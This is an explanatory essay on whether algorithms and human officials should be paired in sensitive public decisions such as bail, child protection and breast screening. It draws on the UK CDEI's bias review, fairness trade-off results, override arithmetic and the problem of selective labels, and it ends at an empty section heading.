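# Should algorithms and human decision-makers be paired in highly sensitive public decisions?

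## What does it mean to pair an algorithm with a human decision-maker?

Pairing an algorithm with a human decision-maker means that both influence the decision in an individual case. For example, a judge may read a computer's estimate of the risk that a defendant will reoffend before ruling on bail, a fraud investigator may examine benefit claims that a program has flagged, or a radiologist's reading of a scan may count alongside a program's. Police forces and child protection services use algorithms in similar ways, and public bodies usually promise that a person has the final word. Whether pairing is justified depends on how well it does compared with leaving the decision to the person or the algorithm alone.

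### From data to decision

An algorithm is "a structured process", according to the *Review into bias in algorithmic decision-making* (2020). The review came from the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), an expert committee that the UK government set up to advise it on data-driven technology. A checklist that a clerk follows by hand counts as an algorithm, and the first computer systems in public offices mostly ran rules that people had written in advance. In machine learning, by contrast, a person chooses some past data and a goal, and a learning algorithm searches the data for patterns that serve the goal. The result is a model, which uses facts about a new case to make a prediction. Some models are simple weighted sums, and others are too complex for anyone to follow. In discussions of public decisions, "the algorithm" usually means the finished tool that an official consults.

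In an invented town, a court must either release or detain each person awaiting trial. Analysts collect the records of several thousand defendants whom the court released in earlier years: their age, their previous arrests, any missed court dates, and whether police arrested them again before trial. A learning algorithm fits a model to these records. The model starts everyone at a 10% chance of rearrest before trial, then adds 8 percentage points for each arrest in the past three years, 12 for a missed court date and 7 for being under 25.

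Daniel, who is 22, comes before the court accused of burglary. He has two recent arrests and one missed court date, so the model gives him a risk score of 10 + 16 + 12 + 7 = 45. A risk score is a number or band that estimates how likely an outcome is for one person. Police arrested about 45 in every 100 past defendants with records like Daniel's, but the score does not show whether he belongs with those 45 or the other 55.

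Someone has to set a threshold to turn a score into a recommendation. The town's officials set it at 40, so the judge's screen shows "high risk" and a recommendation to detain the young man. If they had set it at 50, the judge would have seen a recommendation to release him on the same record. The threshold reflects how much risk the town will accept to keep people out of jail, which data alone cannot determine.

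Daniel's lawyer then explains that he missed the court date because he was in hospital. The judge releases him on condition that he reports weekly to the police. This is an override, a person's decision to depart from the algorithm's recommendation. The model had no field for hospital stays, so the override may well have corrected a mistake. It may also have introduced one, if the lawyer's skill was what persuaded the judge. Either way, the outcome goes into the town's records and will affect other people's scores when the analysts refit the model. The CDEI warns of feedback loops at this stage, in which police send more officers to an area because of a model's predictions, make more arrests there, and so produce new data that seem to confirm the model.

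### Two kinds of mistake

Suppose the court scores 100 defendants from the north of the town, and police would rearrest 20 of them if the court released everyone. The base rate is then 20%. The algorithm labels 20 defendants high risk, and 12 of those labels are right. The other eight are false positives, people who would not have been rearrested. Of the 80 defendants labeled low risk, 72 are labeled correctly and eight are false negatives, people whom police would rearrest.

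The algorithm gets 84 cases in 100 right, but a tool that labelled everybody low risk would get 80 right and be useless. Researchers therefore look at two error rates separately. The false positive rate is the share of people who would not be arrested again whom the algorithm labels high risk, here 8 out of 80, or 10%. The false negative rate is the share of people who would be arrested again whom it labels low risk, here 8 out of 20, or 40%. The two mistakes also hurt different people, since a false positive may keep someone in jail for months needlessly, while a false negative may leave someone else a victim.

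### Why the same score can be fair and unfair

The base rate is higher in the south of the town, where police would rearrest 40 in 100 defendants. The same algorithm produces these results.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100 | 100 |
| Would face another arrest (base rate) | 20 | 40 |
| High-risk labels | 20 | 60 |
| High-risk labels that are right | 12 (60%) | 36 (60%) |
| Low-risk labels | 80 | 40 |
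| Low-risk labels that are wrong | 8 (10%) | 4 (10%) |
| False positive rate | 8 of 80 (10%) | 24 of 60 (40%) |
| False negative rate | 8 of 20 (40%) | 4 of 40 (10%) |

The algorithm meets one standard of fairness, equal calibration, because a high-risk label means a 60% chance of another arrest in both districts and a low-risk label means a 10% chance. But it is very unfair by another standard, equal error rates. Among people who would not be arrested again, southerners are four times as likely as northerners to be labeled high-risk.

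The gap does not come from careless design. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived the equation that forces it. Write p for the base rate, PPV for the share of high-risk labels that are right, and FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates. Then:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Among 100 people, the number of correct high-risk labels is 100 × p × (1 − FNR), which is 36 for the south. Each correct label comes with, on average, (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. At a PPV of 60%, that is two wrong labels for every three correct ones, so the south gets 24 wrong labels. All of them fall on the 100 × (1 − p) people who would have stayed out of trouble. In the south that is 60 people, so the false positive rate is 24 out of 60, or 40%. If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, p/(1 − p) differs between them,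 so their false positive rates have to differ too.

The town could insist on equal error rates instead. Suppose the analysts rebuild the tool so that both districts have a false positive rate of 20% and a false negative rate of 25%. A high-risk label is now right 71% of the time in the south (30 of 42 labels) and 48% of the time in the north (15 of 31). A judge who knew this would have good reason to consider a defendant's district when deciding how seriously to take the label. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, make the same objection to scores that are not equally calibrated across groups.

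They also proved a more general result, for scores with any number of bands. Scores can be equally calibrated for two groups, and have the same average in each group among people with the same eventual outcome, only if prediction is perfect or the groups' base rates are equal. Even meeting both conditions approximately requires data close to one of those two cases. The proof applies however the scores are produced, including by a panel of human assessors. Handing the decision back to people therefore keeps the conflict and makes it harder to see, because a judge seldom writes down a threshold. The CDEI's *Interim report* (2019) argues that a human system can leave its definition of fairness vague, whereas people must choose one for an algorithm. Its example is COMPAS, a reoffending score used in American courts, whose critics and defenders were each right by their own measure.

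Neither measure tests whether the base rate is accurate. The town's records show arrests, and police who patrol the south more heavily will arrest more southerners for the same behaviour. Even a perfectly calibrated score would then reflect differences in policing as well as in offending.

### The forms a pair can take

Daniel's hearing is an example of advice, where the algorithm supplies a score or recommendation and a person decides. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public-Sector Decision Making*, observed that algorithms in the most consequential public decisions mostly serve as aids of this kind. An official who sees the score along with the file may never form an independent view, while one who has to commit to a judgement first can compare it with the score. *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet* (2025), a review of 105 studies, found that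 the advice appeared together with the case in 67 of 131 experimental set-ups and after the person's own judgement in only 28. Lay people did 60 of the 108 tasks in the review, and only six tasks concerned the law.

An algorithm can also flag cases for a person to investigate. Imagine a welfare office with 50,000 claims and the staff to examine 500. The algorithm ranks the claims and investigators work down from the top. They have full control over the claims they open, but they never see a fraudulent claim near the bottom of the list. An algorithm can also flag cases after people have judged them. In the breast-screening study *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, two people read every scan and a third settled any disagreement, all without seeing the algorithm's output. If they cleared a woman whom the algorithm had marked for recall,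 two or three senior readers looked again, so the algorithm's flags could only add to the human review.

Breast screening also provides the clearest examples of an algorithm as second reader. Many European programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram, and Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, review studies in which an algorithm replaces one of them. Much then depends on what happens when the two readings differ. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* describes a workflow in which the case closes if the algorithm agrees with the first radiologist and otherwise goes to a second radiologist. Another rule is to recall every woman whom either the radiologist or the algorithm marks as suspicious. This needs no third opinion, but it recalls every woman whom either one wrongly flags.

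Under a deferral rule, some cases go to the algorithm and others to a person. Sossavi and colleagues describe screening designs in which the algorithm clears the lowest-scoring scans, radiologists read the middle, and in some versions the highest scores trigger a recall automatically. In designs where the algorithm clears scans, between 20% and 70% of all scans skipped the radiologists. A Swedish trial, MASAI, was more cautious, giving every scan at least one human reader and using the score to determine whether it got a second. When the algorithm clears a woman's scan, no person has made a decision about her case, even if the programme employs many radiologists.

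All of these arrangements can put a human in the loop, meaning a person who takes part in individual decisions and can depart from the algorithm's output. The CDEI distinguishes this from a human over the loop, who monitors the fairness of the whole process without deciding each case. In Daniel's town, that might be an official who checks every month whether the false positive rate in the south is rising. Such a person can oversee any of these arrangements or a fully automatic system, so a public body can't tell Daniel that a person considered his case just because it has someone over the loop.

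### What makes a public decision highly sensitive

Most uses of algorithms in government are routine, such as sorting the post, and don't need a theory of pairing. The CDEI designed two tests to identify which algorithms public bodies should have to disclose, and they work just as well for finding the uses where pairing matters.

One test is whether the algorithm has significant influence, meaning that its output is likely to affect the overall decision in a meaningful way, for instance by assessing risk or sorting applications into categories, and does more than automate a routine step. The other is whether the decision is significant, meaning that it directly affects the life of an individual or group. The CDEI based this second test on the Data Protection Act 2018, which refers to an adverse legal effect or something that similarly affects a person. The CDEI extended the Act's definition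 from fully automated decisions to those in which people take part.

A decision has to pass both tests, so the tool must strongly influence it and the outcome must be serious. A chatbot that suggests a page on a government website fails because the outcome is trivial, despite the chatbot's strong influence. Software that prints the letter after an official has refused a benefit also fails, since it has almost no influence on a serious outcome. A tool that rates people as high, medium or low risk passes both. Influence can be harder to judge than in these examples, because it depends on the staff as well as the design. A score that caseworkers are free to ignore, but in practice always follow, has a strong influence. Current UK guidance, *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS*, keeps the influence test but also covers any tool that deals directly with the public, so it would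 include the chatbot.

The CDEI asks for particular care in areas such as social care, criminal justice and benefits, and wherever people have little trust in the institution. It also notes that someone who needs a benefit or is accused of burglary cannot take the case to another state, whereas a customer who dislikes how a bank uses data can change banks.

### Three things to compare

Judging a pair requires comparing how the person alone, the algorithm alone, and the pair perform on the same cases. "Algorithm alone" means that no person is involved in deciding individual cases, though people still chose the data, the goal and the threshold.

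*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) names the possible results. Among the 100 northern defendants, the algorithm alone makes 16 mistakes. Suppose the judge alone makes 25. If the judge makes 28 with the algorithm's help, that is impairment. If the pair makes 20, that is augmentation, meaning the pair does better than the person alone. If the pair makes fewer than 16, that is complementarity, meaning it does better than either one alone. A court that compared the pair's 20 mistakes only with its past record of 25 would call the scheme a success, although the algorithm alone would have made 16.

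Counting mistakes is a simplification because it treats a needless detention and a wrong release as equally bad. Suppose the judge's 25 mistakes are 21 needless detentions (false positives) and four wrong releases (false negatives), while the algorithm makes eight of each. Chouldechova cites estimates that a false negative is from 2.6 to more than 15 times as bad as a false positive. At 2.6, the algorithm alone does better than the judge alone. Above 3.25, the judge does better, although the town could respond by lowering the algorithm's threshold, which would require a new comparison.

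## What did the CDEI conclude about pairing?

The CDEI concluded that people should stay involved in decisions that can change someone's life, and that algorithms can make those decisions fairer if organisations check the results of the whole process. It also described several ways the person in a pair can fail. It included no test of whether a pair does better than a person or an algorithm alone.

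In the October 2018 Budget, the government asked for an investigation of bias in algorithmic decisions. The CDEI had an independent board, and the government had to respond publicly to its recommendations. *Landscape Summary* (Rovatsos, Mittelstadt and Koene, 2019) surveyed the existing research for the investigation. An interim report came out in the same month as the survey, and the pandemic delayed the final review from March to November 2020.

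The review covered recruitment, financial services, policing and local government, which the CDEI chose because each involves many serious decisions about individuals, a growing interest in machine learning and a history of bias. It did not study medicine, so its argument does not cover screening programmes where an algorithm reads scans alongside radiologists. It concentrated on bias and largely set accuracy aside, but a tool that made decisions worse by the same amount for every group would pass a test for bias.

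In the Ada Lovelace Institute's article *Accountability for algorithms* (2020), the head of the Institute for the Future of Work, one of the review's three independent advisers, criticised the brief for a different reason. The adviser thought the contested word "bias" had narrowed the brief towards individual prejudice, when algorithms also carry forward inequalities from the society that produced their data. The article still praised the CDEI for recognising harm to whole groups.

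### The argument for keeping both

The CDEI starts its argument with the flaws of human decision-makers. It cites British research in which applicants from ethnic minorities had to send up to 60% more job applications than white applicants to get a positive reply. Human decision-makers also vary in competence, concentration and mood, and can't always explain their reasons, even to themselves.

An algorithm gives the same answer to the same record every time, and officials can test it by changing one input. Suppose officials in Daniel's town worry that their model gives too much weight to age. Analysts can rerun last year's cases as if every defendant were over 25 and count how many recommendations change. Daniel's score would fall from 45 to 38, below the threshold of 40, so they would learn that his age had changed the recommendation from release to detention. They can't ask a judge to decide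 last year's cases afresh with one fact changed.

Consistency also spreads mistakes, because a flaw in a model affects everyone it scores, whereas a careless judge harms only the people in that judge's court. The CDEI adds that suppliers sell the same software to many organisations, so a job applicant could be unfairly rejected by one company after another for the same reason.

Algorithms also miss whatever their data leave out, such as Daniel's stay in hospital. The CDEI's own example is a police officer who must judge whether a minor breach of the law deserves any action. Officers can use that discretion sensibly or to favour people they like. Even so, the CDEI found it "hard to imagine" that automated decisions could fully replace human judgement in policing or social services, where officials must often act on limited information.

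Whether this justifies a pair depends on whether the judge corrects more mistakes than they introduce, a comparison that the CDEI sets up but does not calculate. The algorithm in Daniel's town makes 16 mistakes in 100 cases. If the judge's overrides correct six of them and introduce four new ones, the pair makes 14 mistakes, fewer than the algorithm alone. If they correct six and introduce nine, the pair makes 19. Knowing things that the algorithm does not know therefore does not guarantee a better result, because a judge who can override the score can also introduce errors.

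The CDEI concluded that the decision process should be judged as a whole. In its interim report, it traced bias to three sources: the data, the design of the algorithm, and the way people act on its output. Checking the algorithm alone covers only the first two. In its final review, the CDEI advised organisations that the key measure of an algorithm's fairness is its effect on the whole decision process. It also concluded that biased historical data does not rule out using an algorithm, since the same data can help expose and correct the bias.

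In 2019 the CDEI asked whether it was enough for a system to be less biased than the people it replaced. In 2020 it concluded that organisations should at least match their previous standards of fairness, accountability and transparency, and in many cases exceed them. That is the test for augmentation, and none of the CDEI's rules of thumb requires complementarity.

### How the person in the pair can fail

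The CDEI warned that officials may rely on a score too much and stop using their professional judgement. Officials may also feel too uneasy about a score to use it, or ignore it only where their own bias suggests a different level of risk, which researchers call selective adherence.

Selective adherence can do harm even when the algorithm stays the same. In Daniel's town, the algorithm labels 60 southerners and 20 northerners high risk, or three to one. Suppose a judge overrides half of the northern labels and none of the southern ones. The court detains 60 southerners and ten northerners, or six to one, although southerners are only twice as likely to be arrested again. Each override might look like a reasonable use of discretion, so someone would have to count the overrides to notice the pattern.

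Cressida Dick, who then led London's Metropolitan Police, argued that police officers may be better than most professionals at treating an algorithm's output sceptically, because weighing the reliability of evidence is part of their job. The CDEI reported her argument but offered no data for it. The CDEI itself advised forces to treat an algorithm's output as police intelligence and attach a rating of how uncertain the prediction is. Officers would then see a score as evidence that might be weak.

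The CDEI also asked whether a person's role is meaningful, including whether they understand the algorithm and its limits well enough to oversee it, whether the organisation gives them the power to do so, and whether they could bring bias back in.

The CDEI's findings on local government show why the power to override an algorithm may mean little in practice. Councils feared that staff would take the blame for not following up a lead if the case later went wrong. For example, if an algorithm marks a child as high risk, a social worker overrides it and the child comes to harm, there will be a record that she dismissed a warning. If she investigates needlessly, the family suffers, but she will appear careful. She therefore has a strong reason not to override the warning. Some councils put off buying such tools altogether because following up the results would cost too much.

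The CDEI also wanted people over the loop who understood the model well enough to judge whether it was working fairly. Avon and Somerset Constabulary, for example, rechecks its predictive models every quarter. Those checks should catch a model that has gone out of date, but they could miss an officer who ignores scores selectively unless the force also examines how its officers use the scores. West Midlands Police has an outside ethics committee that reviews its data projects, but someone from a civil society group warned that such committees could become a "fig leaf" for a debate that the police ought to have with the public.

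### A medical school, a council and the 2020 exams

In 1988 the Commission for Racial Equality, then the UK's regulator for race discrimination, found that St George's medical school in London had discriminated through a computer program it used when inviting applicants to interview. The program was biased against women and people with non-European names. The CDEI uses the case to show that algorithmic bias is an old problem. The case also shows the drawback of pairs where the algorithm acts first, since interviewers could do nothing for candidates whom the program had screened out.

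Bristol City Council's Integrated Analytical Hub also puts the algorithm first, though its purpose is to help people. The council built it in response to the government's Troubled Families programme, which paid local authorities for identifying and supporting families at risk. The hub combined 35 datasets, including school attendance, crime statistics, domestic abuse records and adults' involvement in drug and alcohol programmes. The council used this data to predict which families were most at risk and offered them help.

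The CDEI saw advantages in the council building its own tool, because the council kept control of the data and had to understand their quality. But in-house projects need expertise that many councils can't afford, and the council bears the loss if a project fails. The datasets also pose a risk, since councils hold more information about some people than others. A parent who gets help for a drinking problem from a public programme may appear in the hub, while one who pays a private clinic may not. The model could then overstate the first family's risk and miss the second family. The CDEI gave no figures on the hub's accuracy or on whether it helped Bristol's staff choose families better.

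The 2020 exam grades are the most instructive case because the pairing looked sensible in principle. When the pandemic closed exam halls, governments across the UK combined teachers' assessments with a statistical process meant to keep the spread of grades close to that of earlier years. Teachers knew their pupils, but some graded more generously than others, and the statistical process could even out those differences. Each method seemed to make up for the other's weakness, much as the CDEI's general argument suggests.

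An invented example shows the problem. One pupil in ten at a school usually earns the top grade, but this year four of its 20 pupils deserve it. A process that holds the school to its past record gives out only two top grades, so two pupils lose theirs because of how earlier pupils did. The process starts with the teachers' knowledge of these pupils, but the statistical step then overrides it. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an April 2026 article on the OECD's AI site, reports that the algorithm unfairly benefited private school pupils and held down grades at publicly funded schools. The governments changed their approach after widespread criticism.

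The CDEI had finished most of its work by then and had no direct role in assessing the exam regulator's method. Roger Taylor, who chaired the CDEI, also chaired Ofqual, the regulator for England, and recused himself from changes to the final review after the controversy. The review therefore lists the kinds of fairness at stake, such as fairness between year groups, between schools and to each pupil, without concluding which should have taken priority.

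### What evidence it had

The CDEI drew on Rovatsos and colleagues' survey, an open call for evidence, interviews with companies, polling, research on public attitudes to algorithms in banking, and technical work on reducing bias. It also commissioned the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security think tank, to study data analytics in policing. None of this was a trial in which people decided the same cases with and without an algorithm.

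RUSI's research dealt most directly with algorithms in sensitive public decisions. RUSI sent freedom of information requests to every police force in England and Wales, interviewed more than 60 people from police forces, technology firms, universities, civil society and government, and held discussions with experts. It described tools such as Durham's HART, which sorts people by how likely they are to offend within two years, and found widespread concern that forces had no national guidance. These interviews can reveal what police do and what worries them, but not whether officers make better decisions with a score than without one.

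The CDEI cited evidence that statistical tools can predict reoffending, while noting that experts disagree about whether such predictions are valid for individuals. It also cited research on discrimination by people, such as the job application studies, but it had nothing comparable on people and algorithms working together. It acknowledged that the evidence for the benefits and cost-effectiveness of police algorithms was limited, and that it was "far less clear" whether algorithms carried more or less risk of bias than the human processes that preceded them.

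That matched the state of research at the time. Rovatsos and colleagues found that many writers had plausible fears about biased algorithms, but few studies had measured the algorithms' effects on real decisions. They also found little research on how well methods of reducing bias worked outside the laboratory. The CDEI's case for pairing is therefore a reasoned hypothesis, and the CDEI proposed a way to test it. As early as 2019, it wanted police to try new tools in controlled conditions before adopting them, and it noted that forces had no clear framework for such trials.

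### From Recommendation 16 to a public register

The CDEI also struggled to find out which algorithms public bodies were using. It cites a *Guardian* investigation that found at least 140 of 408 councils had bought software for tasks such as detecting benefit fraud or identifying children at risk. When researchers at Cardiff University sent freedom of information requests to learn more, a fifth of the requests were delayed or went unanswered.

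The CDEI's remedy, Recommendation 16, called for a mandatory duty on all public bodies to publish information about any algorithm with a significant influence on significant decisions about individuals. They would have to explain why they chose to use the algorithm, what type it was, how it fitted into the whole decision and what they had done to ensure fair treatment. The CDEI's draft list of what to publish included how people oversee individual decisions and the process as a whole.

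The CDEI did not ask for a new law on algorithmic bias or for a new regulator. It argued that separate rules for algorithms would create different standards for human and algorithmic decisions, which would be unworkable, and that the government should first clarify existing law. The Ada Lovelace Institute article called this the review's "Achilles' heel". It argued that voluntary guidance and self-regulation had already failed, so Parliament should pass an Accountability for Algorithms Act requiring developers and users to assess effects on equality in advance. The article supported the transparency duty but wanted it to cover private companies too.

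The CDEI's point about double standards is strong because most of the decisions it studied involve both a person and an algorithm. But later events supported the critic's view of voluntary measures. The government published the first version of its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template for describing algorithmic tools, in November 2021, and its use was voluntary at first. The Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reported 59 published records in May 2025, 53 of them from the previous 12 months, so only six had appeared in the Standard's first two and a half years. The jump came after the government made publication compulsory for central departments in 2024, through policy rather than the kind of Act the critic wanted.

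Even then, progress was slow. When there were 59 records, the Open Government Partnership, an international network that promotes transparency, observed that a mandate alone does not bring immediate action, because departments have to search through large amounts of data to find their tools. The government set a deadline, and by December 2025 departments had published records for all the in-scope tools they had identified by that March, according to the Government Digital Service's *Working in the open*. That exercise left out arm's-length bodies, the agencies and regulators that work at a distance from ministers. *Designing transparency for government AI* puts the total at 125 records in April 2026. Tesseract's undated independent collection, *The closest thing to a public register of government AI*, has 136 records from 73 public bodies, an average of fewer than two each.

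The register's coverage still falls well short of Recommendation 16. The Government Digital Service's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* limits the duty to publish records to central government and only encourages the wider public sector to take part. Durham Constabulary does not have to publish a record for HART, and Bristol would not have to publish one for a tool like its hub. Private employers and banks are also outside the scheme. The compulsory register therefore does not cover most decisions in the four sectors the CDEI studied.

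The CDEI became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, a team inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In March 2024, according to the unit's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2024), it launched a new public collection of records with the government's Central Digital and Data Office. The teams responsible for the Standard are now part of the Government Digital Service. In 2020 the CDEI had asked the government to decide whether a central department, a regulator or the CDEI itself should coordinate this work, which is now done inside central government.

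The Standard does cover human oversight. The version described by OECD OPSI, the OECD's observatory of public sector innovation, has five headings for detailed information: who is responsible for the tool, its purpose, the wider decision process and human oversight, its technical details and data, and its risks. Public bodies write the records themselves. No heading is devoted to the results of the joint decision, such as how often officials override the tool or how often they are right to. Outside researchers have not filled this gap. Tesseract catalogued each tool's owner, name, description and date, but not what the bodies wrote about oversight. In March 2026 the Government Digital Service examined whether the records improve public understanding and trust, not whether officials paired with these tools make better decisions.

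## When can a pair do better than either alone, and how often does it?

When an algorithm is more accurate than the person it is paired with, the pair can outperform the algorithm only if the person corrects more mistakes than they introduce. In experiments, people on average do better with an algorithm's help than without it, but the average pair does worse than its better member would have done alone.

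### The broken leg

The American psychologist Paul Meehl, who compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple formulas in the 1950s, gave the classic example of when a person should overrule a formula. Suppose a formula uses facts such as a professor's age and subject to predict a 90% chance that he will go to the cinema tonight. A friend then mentions that the professor has just broken his leg. The formula doesn't account for broken legs because they are too rare to have affected the data behind it, so anyone who hears the news should ignore the 90%.

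Daniel's stay in hospital is a milder example, because it made the 12 points for his missed court date misleading.

A person can also help without any extra information if they and the algorithm make mistakes on different cases. A radiologist and a program may read the same scans and miss different tumours, so each can catch some that the other misses. If both miss the same tumours, no way of combining their readings will find them.

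Broken-leg cases make it look easier than it is to know when to override an algorithm. Officials often have weaker reasons, such as a defendant's manner in court or a feeling that a family is hiding something. Some of these reasons are good, but an official who treats them all as decisive will often overrule an algorithm that was right.

### Counting the overrides

Suppose an algorithm is right in 800 of 1,000 cases and an official working alone is right in 700. When they work as a pair, the official overrides 150 of the algorithm's recommendations. Each case has only two possible answers, so every override either corrects a mistake or introduces one. If 60 of the overrides are right, the pair corrects 60 mistakes and introduces 90, so it gets 770 cases right, fewer than the algorithm alone. If 90 are right, it gets 830 cases right, more than either alone. So when all mistakes are equally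 serious, overrides help only if more than half of them are right.

That is a demanding standard for an official who is less accurate than the algorithm. If their mistakes are unrelated, the official would be right in 70% of the algorithm's 200 mistakes, or 140 cases, and wrong in 30% of its 800 successes, or 240 cases. The two would disagree in 380 cases, and the official would be right in 37% of them. An official who overrode 150 of those cases at random would get about 55 right, so one who gets 60 right is choosing little better than chance. To get 90 right, the official needs some sense of which disagreements are the algorithm's mistakes. If the official could always tell, the pair would get 940 cases right.

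*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves a general version of this rule. It assumes that the person never departs from an answer on which both agree. If the algorithm is the more accurate partner, the pair beats both members if and only if more than half of the person's overrides are right. If the person is more accurate, the condition is instead that the algorithm is right in more than half of the cases where the person gives way.

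They then examined seven medical studies. In each, clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw a program's answer, and made a final decision. In the table, an override is any final decision that differed from the program's answer. The last column comes from adding up the counts Campagner and colleagues published.

| Study | Clinicians alone | Algorithm alone | Pair | Overrides that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
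| Knee MRI scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 203 of 452 (45%) |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 72 of 174 (41%) |
| Endoscopy: bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 414 of 1,116 (37%) |
| Endoscopy: inflamed bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 339 of 699 (48%) |
| Endoscopy: ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 546 of 906 (60%) |
| Endoscopy: colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 1,199 of 1,623 (74%) |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 55 of 80 (69%) |

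The pair did better than either alone in the three studies where the clinicians were stronger than the algorithm. In the four where the algorithm was stronger, fewer than half of the overrides were right, and the pair did worse than the algorithm alone.

In the first pattern, clinicians fell short mostly by sticking to their own wrong answers. By Campagner and colleagues' own counts, clinicians in all four studies kept their first answer in at least two-thirds of the cases where the program disagreed with it, and in 87% of them in the knee study. Campagner and colleagues call the pattern a "dominance trap" and suggest instead that a strong algorithm makes people too passive to correct it. The evidence is limited, because five of the seven studies used a simulated program, so the results depend partly on which mistakes the researchers gave it.

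### When one mistake costs more than the other

The halfway rule holds only if all mistakes are equally bad. Suppose that a right override prevents a loss of A and a wrong one causes a loss of B. If q is the share of overrides that are right, overriding helps when q × A is greater than (1 − q) × B, so q must exceed B/(A + B).

Suppose a judge detains some people whom the algorithm recommends releasing, in a town that considers a wrong release four times as bad as a needless detention. A right override prevents a wrong release, so A = 4, and a wrong one causes a needless detention, so B = 1. The break-even share of right overrides is 1/(4 + 1), or 20%. If 45 of the judge's 150 overrides are right, they prevent 45 × 4 = 180 units of loss, and the other 105 overrides cause 105 units. The town is better off by 75 units, even though the share of correct decisions falls from 80% to 74%.

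When the judge instead releases people whom the algorithm recommends detaining, A = 1 and B = 4, so the overrides do harm unless at least 80% of them are right. A public body that reports one overall figure for how often its staff's overrides are right could therefore hide that overrides help in one direction and do harm in the other.

The same formula gives the trade-off between errors implied by an algorithm's threshold. Officials in Daniel's town set theirs at 40%, which makes sense if a wrong release is 1.5 times as bad as a needless detention, since 1/(1.5 + 1) is 40%. By that standard, the judge should release Daniel if they put his risk below 40% after hearing about the hospital. Without the 12 points for the missed court date, his score would be 33, which is below the threshold.

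### Better than the person, worse than the algorithm

The pair that gets 77% right achieves augmentation, because the official alone gets 70%, but not complementarity, because the algorithm alone gets 80%. A study that did not test the algorithm alone would report only the pair's gain over the official.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which pairs did better than either people or the algorithm alone on one task but not on another, with the same design and the same kind of participants. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone got 55% right, the algorithm 73% and the pair 69%, so the algorithm helped people, but the pair did worse than the algorithm alone. In identifying birds in photographs, people alone got 81% right, the algorithm 73% and the pair 90%.

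Researchers often don't measure how well the AI does alone, so their results can't show whether the pair did better than either would have alone. For a later review, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, collected 1,955 measurements of how much people gained from working with generative AI, which produces text or images. Only 171 included a score for the AI working alone.

Augmentation, where the pair does better than the person alone, is still the right test when law or safety rules out fully automatic decisions, since a public body must then choose between a person and a pair. The algorithm's own score is also worth knowing, because the gap between it and the pair's score is the accuracy the public gives up by having a person decide.

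### The outcomes nobody sees

To judge an override, someone has to know what would have happened without it. If the judge detains Daniel, nobody will learn whether police would have arrested him again. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels, because they see outcomes for only some decisions. For example, they can observe reoffending only among people whom a court released. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists instances from child welfare, hiring, policing, lending, auditing and medical testing. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that medical researchers have studied a version of the problem, called verification bias, since at least the 1980s. They can misjudge a test's accuracy if only some patients have the definitive examination.

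Missing outcomes can make an algorithm look better than it is. Suppose judges notice signs of danger that the records leave out, and detain the people who show them. Among defendants with a score of 30, those released will then be safer than those detained. An analyst who looks only at the released group will underestimate the risk at that score and conclude that an algorithm could safely release many of the people in jail. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) also points out that a model trained on such records estimates the risk of people whom an official has already selected, which differs from the risk of everyone who comes before the official.

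One remedy is to assume that people with the same record carry the same risk whether the judge released or detained them, and that every kind of person has some chance of release. These assumptions yield a single estimate, but the signs of danger in the example violate the first, and the second fails if judges always detain a certain kind of defendant. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) therefore also works out what researchers can conclude without these assumptions, usually a range of possible values.

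Other methods fill in missing outcomes by using differences or agreement among decision-makers. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses their differences. If courts assign cases to judges at random, a lenient judge will release some people whom a strict one would have detained, and their later records help show what happens when such people are released. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) uses decisions that experts make consistently. It applies this to a child-maltreatment hotline, where an outcome appears only if a call-taker refers the report for investigation. This works badly if the experts share a bias, because the method then treats their shared mistake as correct.

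A randomised trial can show more with weaker assumptions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposes randomising the cases in which the official sees the algorithm's recommendation, a design that researchers have tried in at least one American court system. Suppose judges decide 1,000 cases without seeing a score and 1,000 after seeing one, and in each group they detain 300 people and release 700. Police later arrest 140 of the people released in the first group and 100 of those released in the second.

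Because the groups were formed at random, each contains about the same number of people who would be arrested if released, although nobody knows that number. With the score, judges wrongly released 40 fewer of these people, so they must have rightly detained 40 more. They detained 300 people in both groups, so they must also have needlessly detained 40 fewer. Researchers can therefore work out that the score prevented about 80 mistakes without learning what any detained person would have done.

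The algorithm alone is harder to assess. Suppose it would release 600 of the 700 people whom the judges released without a score, and police arrested 70 of those 600. It would also release 100 people whom the judges detained, and there is no record of how many of them would have been arrested if released. The algorithm would therefore make between 70 and 170 wrong releases, compared with the judges' 140. In this case the trial can show whether judges do better with the algorithm than without it (augmentation), but not whether they also do better than the algorithm alone (complementarity).

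According to the commentary *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, the method's central assumption is that a person's outcome depends only on the decision in their own case, not on who or what made it. The assumption would fail if, for example, defendants behaved differently after learning that a computer had recommended their release.

### From Meehl's formulas to generative AI

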